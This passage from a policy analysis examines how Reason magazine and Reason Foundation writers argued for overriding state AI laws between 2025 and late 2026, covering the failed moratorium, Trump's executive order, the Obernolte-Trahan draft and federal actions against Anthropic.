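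The difference matters because a bar on design laws would leave an election deepfake ban in force. Elsewhere in the commentary, they want to stop all bills "singling out" AI, which would cover all of their examples and a large share of the AI laws states have passed. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a New York University count that 41 states passed 107 laws relating directly to AI in 2024. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other non-consensual sexual images, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required disclosure of its use.

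The argument is easier to defend if it covers only state laws on how companies build large models. Building them is a national business with high fixed costs, and Fu and Phillips-Robins saw the best case for federal rules there, though they thought a general override unnecessary. But states have long regulated mortgage decisions, schools and policing. Gulker and Scribner never explain why an argument about how companies design models should also justify overriding state rules on how landlords use them.

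Reason also overstates the support for its argument in two places. It presents the White House AI Action Plan as backing a moratorium on new state AI laws, but Fu and Phillips-Robins read the plan as endorsing "a more limited version" of preemption. It says the 2025 proposal exempted generally applicable laws, but the House wording exempted those laws only if they met other conditions too.

### A pause before federal rules, or no AI rules at all

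O'Donoghue called the moratorium "a prohibition, not preemption", because it came with no federal rules. She noted that even the tobacco industry, when it asked Congress to override state smoking rules in 1965, accepted that it would need federal warning labels. Hester and Marcus likewise objected that the moratorium would have blocked 20 states' election deepfake laws without any federal alternative.

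This is a serious problem for Frazier because the bill set no deadline for Congress to write the national framework for safety, ethics and accountability that his "strategic pause" was meant to produce. The pause might even have made that framework less likely. In the cases Fu and Phillips-Robins studied, Congress tended to act when an industry feared a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one. Food manufacturers lobbied for national nutrition labels in the late 1980s because many states were considering their own, and carmakers asked for national emissions standards once New York and Pennsylvania looked likely to join California. A ten-year moratorium would have given AI companies relief from state rules without requiring anything in return.

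The objection is weaker against Gulker and Scribner, who do not think removing state AI laws leaves a gap. They write that comprehensive AI legislation may prove desirable one day, "but that day has not arrived", and that governments at every level should enforce the laws they have. Their position depends on existing law being adequate, which is doubtful for software suppliers. Some other libertarians take a different view. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal AI framework could benefit consumers and industry if it is a single statute that preempts state law.

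Because the Senate had already rejected one moratorium, Gulker and Scribner also offered a fallback: states could voluntarily refrain from regulating AI, or pass laws like Montana's Right to Compute. They describe that law as affirming that current law applies to AI and establishing basic individual freedoms in computing. They claimed only that such laws would "partially mitigate" the work of more active legislators. Montana's law might well discourage new AI rules there, but it would not affect rules in other states, such as California.

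## What has Reason said about later attempts to override state AI laws?

After the Senate struck the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, the White House and its allies in Congress tried to stop state AI laws through the annual defence bill, then an executive order, then a request for legislation. Writers at Reason magazine wanted a single national standard but mostly doubted that Congress would pass one. By mid-2026 they were also attacking the federal government's own controls on AI, which made it harder to argue for leaving AI regulation to the federal government.

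The White House's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, was a list of tasks for federal agencies and had no power over state law. Agencies with discretionary AI funding were to consider whether a state's AI rules would waste the money, though the plan left room for "prudent" state laws. Gulker and Scribner's August commentary for Reason Foundation took the plan as its starting point and relied partly on the assumption that one federal government would hold back more reliably than 50 legislatures. They conceded that readers might think restraint from Washington unlikely, but replied that "expecting similar restraint in 50 statehouses at once is all but impossible".

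In the magazine's October 2025 issue, Jack Nicastro (2025) wrote about California and New York in *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*. He reported that some people saw the Senate vote as a win for federalism, while others thought Congress had abdicated its power over interstate commerce, harming American companies and perhaps the country's lead over its rivals. Nicastro leaned towards the second view. He wrote that federalism works best when state experiments stay contained, and he quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment."

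Chilson's line works well against the idea of states as laboratories when a rule concerns how companies train large models, but it works poorly when a city bans rent-setting algorithms, because the ban mostly affects the city's own landlords and tenants.

### The defence bill

Congress almost always passes the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy each year, so members try to attach measures that would fail alone. According to the Center for American Progress, reports came out on 17 November 2025 that House Republican leaders were considering using the bill to preempt state AI laws, and Trump backed the idea on social media the next day. But the defence bill, unlike the budget bill, needed 60 votes in the Senate. LawAI, a legal research group, thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed but expected the debate over preemption to continue.

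Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI*, published on 4 December, reported that the House Republicans Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy opposed the provision as federal overreach. Massie is one of the most libertarian members of Congress, so the dispute divided Reason's own readers. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had already said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. The writer did not expect a separate bill to get 60 votes in the Senate either, because Blackburn and Josh Hawley were opposed.

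The writer called concerns about federal overreach "understandable" but still favoured a national framework, mainly because, as Frazier had argued, many different state laws would burden small companies most. The writer suggested that readers who distrusted Big Tech should ask why Anthropic was calling for regulation. That is a reasonable question, but they could also ask why Microsoft and Meta had made the moratorium a top priority. Large AI companies were on both sides, so their lobbying doesn't show which policy protects them from competition.

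The December article also called for more federal law than the Foundation had, in the form of a "nationwide regulatory framework" that would give developers clarity. Gulker and Scribner had thought comprehensive AI legislation premature.

The article's writer cited the National Conference of State Legislatures for the claim that 38 states passed about 100 AI measures "in July 2025". This is almost certainly a total for the year up to July, since most state legislatures had finished their sessions by then. That total is plausible, because New York University's count for all of 2024 was similar.

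The article's forecast was right, and Republicans failed to get preemption into the defence bill.

### The executive order of 11 December

The White House held back a draft order on state AI laws that leaked in November, after Republican lawmakers complained that it violated federalism. Trump signed a version of it on 11 December. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflicted with federal AI policy and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. According to DC Journal's *AI regulatory governance in 2026*, this money was "non-deployment" BEAD funds, which are left over once a state has paid for its internet connections. Other agencies were directed to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

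As Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape* notes, the order "does not itself preempt, repeal, or invalidate any state AI law". Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law. An executive order instructs the president's own agencies, and it can override state law only by using a power that the Constitution or Congress has already given the executive.

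The task force therefore had to persuade judges, and it could argue that a state law placed too heavy a burden on interstate commerce, a claim that rarely succeeds, or that the law conflicted with an existing federal rule. The state could keep enforcing its law until a court agreed. Withholding grants was also legally risky, because a state that lost money could challenge Commerce's authority under the broadband statute to add a condition about AI. The task force, which the Justice Department set up on 9 January 2026, had filed no lawsuits when Baker Botts wrote, before the order's March deadlines.

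*Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, criticised the administration for targeting state laws well before it had a durable federal framework. The same objection had also applied to the moratorium.

Nicastro's report on the order for the magazine included the views of both critics and supporters. He wrote more as an advocate in *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, published online in April 2026 and in print in the May issue. He regretted that Congress had been "unable and unwilling" to preempt the growing patchwork of state AI laws, and he accepted that the president could not create a national framework alone.

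He also said the order explicitly exempts state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure, and governments' own purchase and use of AI. The exemption is narrower than that suggests. It applies only to the legislative proposal the order commissions, where it limits what the White House may ask Congress to preempt, and it does not stop the task force from suing over a state's child safety law.

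### A request to Congress and a bipartisan draft

The White House released its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. The last of its seven recommendations asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens", which Free State Foundation (2026) welcomed as "exactly what the moment calls for". According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), the framework would also shield developers from lawsuits and avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the framework as a call to action for Congress in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*. The framework, like the order, left every state law in force.

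Kraus (2026) noted in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* that House Speaker Mike Johnson supported the framework. Bloomberg Government thought a lack of consensus could doom it. Nicastro also thought Congress was too divided to pass a stand-alone AI bill. His article came out three weeks after the framework but didn't mention it, perhaps because the print issue had already closed when the framework was released.

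Coalitions of advocacy groups also issued letters on preemption on 28 January and 24 March. Reason Foundation is not among the listed signatories of either letter, and the lists do not show why.

Democrats joined a preemption proposal on 4 June, when Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more members of each party joined the release. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) invited comments before Obernolte and Trahan formally introduced a bill. Allison Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call that the 269-page text dealt mainly with model safety and AI's effects on workers, and would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the preemption clause.

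The draft offered the states much more than the moratorium had. It would have lasted three years instead of ten, covered only laws on developing AI instead of nearly all AI laws, and replaced the state laws with federal rules. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a free-market technology think tank, argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preemption could not happen without this kind of bipartisan deal.

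The draft presents the Foundation with an awkward choice. It limits preemption to AI development, which roughly matches the narrower version of what Gulker and Scribner wanted, but it also includes the comprehensive federal legislation they did not want yet. If Jung is right about the votes, libertarians who want preemption will probably have to accept some federal AI rules they would otherwise oppose.

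### Washington as the stricter regulator

The argument for preemption assumed that the federal government would regulate lightly, which became much harder to assume in 2026. Nicastro wrote in his spring article that the administration had "flip-flopped" at the end of February. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Trump banned federal agencies from contracting with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had it labelled a supply chain risk. Nicastro ended by quoting Dean Ball, a former technology adviser to the Trump administration, who said the US government was now "the most aggressive regulator of artificial intelligence in the world".

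Reason's writers were briefly more hopeful in June. On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary programme for companies to share new models with the government and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The next day, in Reason's *Do You Trust the Government to Control AI?*, Elizabeth Nolan Brown called the White House's approach "admirably restrained", but qualified this with "at least this week". She also quoted Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who approved of the voluntary approach but warned that vague criteria could let officials use the programme against companies they disliked.

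Later events supported her caveat more than her praise. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which barred foreign nationals from accessing them even inside the United States. Froman called the result a de facto ban in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* and wrote that he could not use the model himself. The government lifted the controls about two weeks later, but Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) still described federal AI policy as a mess.

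Nick Gillespie attacked federal controls on AI in a 24 June Reason article, *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* He thought they would hurt consumers more than Anthropic or OpenAI. He compared the situation to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook was ready to accept regulation and acknowledged that big companies could comply more easily than small ones. That year, Congress passed a law against online sex trafficking that in his view stifled some lawful speech and commerce.

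This is a problem for supporters of preemption, but state laws would not have solved it. A state can add to federal restrictions but cannot lift them, so California's freedom to regulate AI did not help Anthropic in June. A libertarian can consistently want the federal government to block state AI laws and to limit its own regulation.

The events of 2026 weaken Gulker and Scribner's bet that the federal government was more likely than the states to show restraint. California, New York and Illinois all regulate the most advanced models, but none requires developers to get the state's permission before releasing one. In less than four months, and without a new AI statute, the federal government shut one company out of federal contracts and forced that company's best models off the market.

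This problem applies less to the Foundation's version of preemption than to the magazine's. A moratorium without new federal rules would give the executive no additional powers over AI companies. The nationwide framework that the magazine's writer wanted in December 2025 might well give it some, unless Congress also limited how agencies could use them.

LawAI instead concluded from the export controls that Congress should legislate soon, because in its view the government had improvised with powers never designed for advanced AI and had given the company no due process. The Obernolte-Trahan draft was the bill it had in mind. Londoño had argued for a single federal statute that preempts state law, and in October he also became concerned with limiting the executive. Londoño (2026) warned in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that there were few clear limits on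 the government's power to punish AI companies, and that this endangered protected speech. A statute that preempted state laws and restrained federal agencies would address both of his concerns, but Trump would have to sign a bill limiting powers his administration had just used.

States continued to regulate AI in the meantime. In September, Josh Pauzé wrote about California's executive order for Reason and described Congress as stalled. Governor Newsom's panel was to consider outside auditors, a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, and a wider definition of the safety incidents that companies must report. Pauzé pointed out that S.B. 1047 had contained similar measures, and that Newsom had said when he vetoed it that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". Pauzé thought that concern still applied. Newsom justified the new order partly by saying that Trump and Congress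 had failed to lead.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Republicans will then lose the budget reconciliation route they used in 2025, because the majority party decides what goes into such a bill. To enact a preemption statute, Democratic leaders would have to bring it to a vote, 60 senators would have to support it, and Trump would have to sign it. A bill that trades federal safety rules for limited preemption, like the June draft, seems to have the most plausible chance of passing.

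The new Congress might also pass something that Reason would like less than the state laws, which is a risk for anyone who asked for a single national standard in 2025. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (19 November 2026), Del Schlangen examined a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban any AI system with even one listed "precursor" trait, including the capacity to automate AI research. Its sponsors had said that today's models can already do this, so Schlangen argued that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. Casar has since talked about a narrower bill on AI that improves itself, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

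The administration can still use lawsuits and grant conditions, and its opponents are still contesting them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has challenged every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (29 November 2026). EPIC contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. A president cannot do so merely by signing an order, but an agency can override state law where Congress has authorized it to. Congress has not passed a general statute preempting state AI laws, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect days before the new Congress begins.
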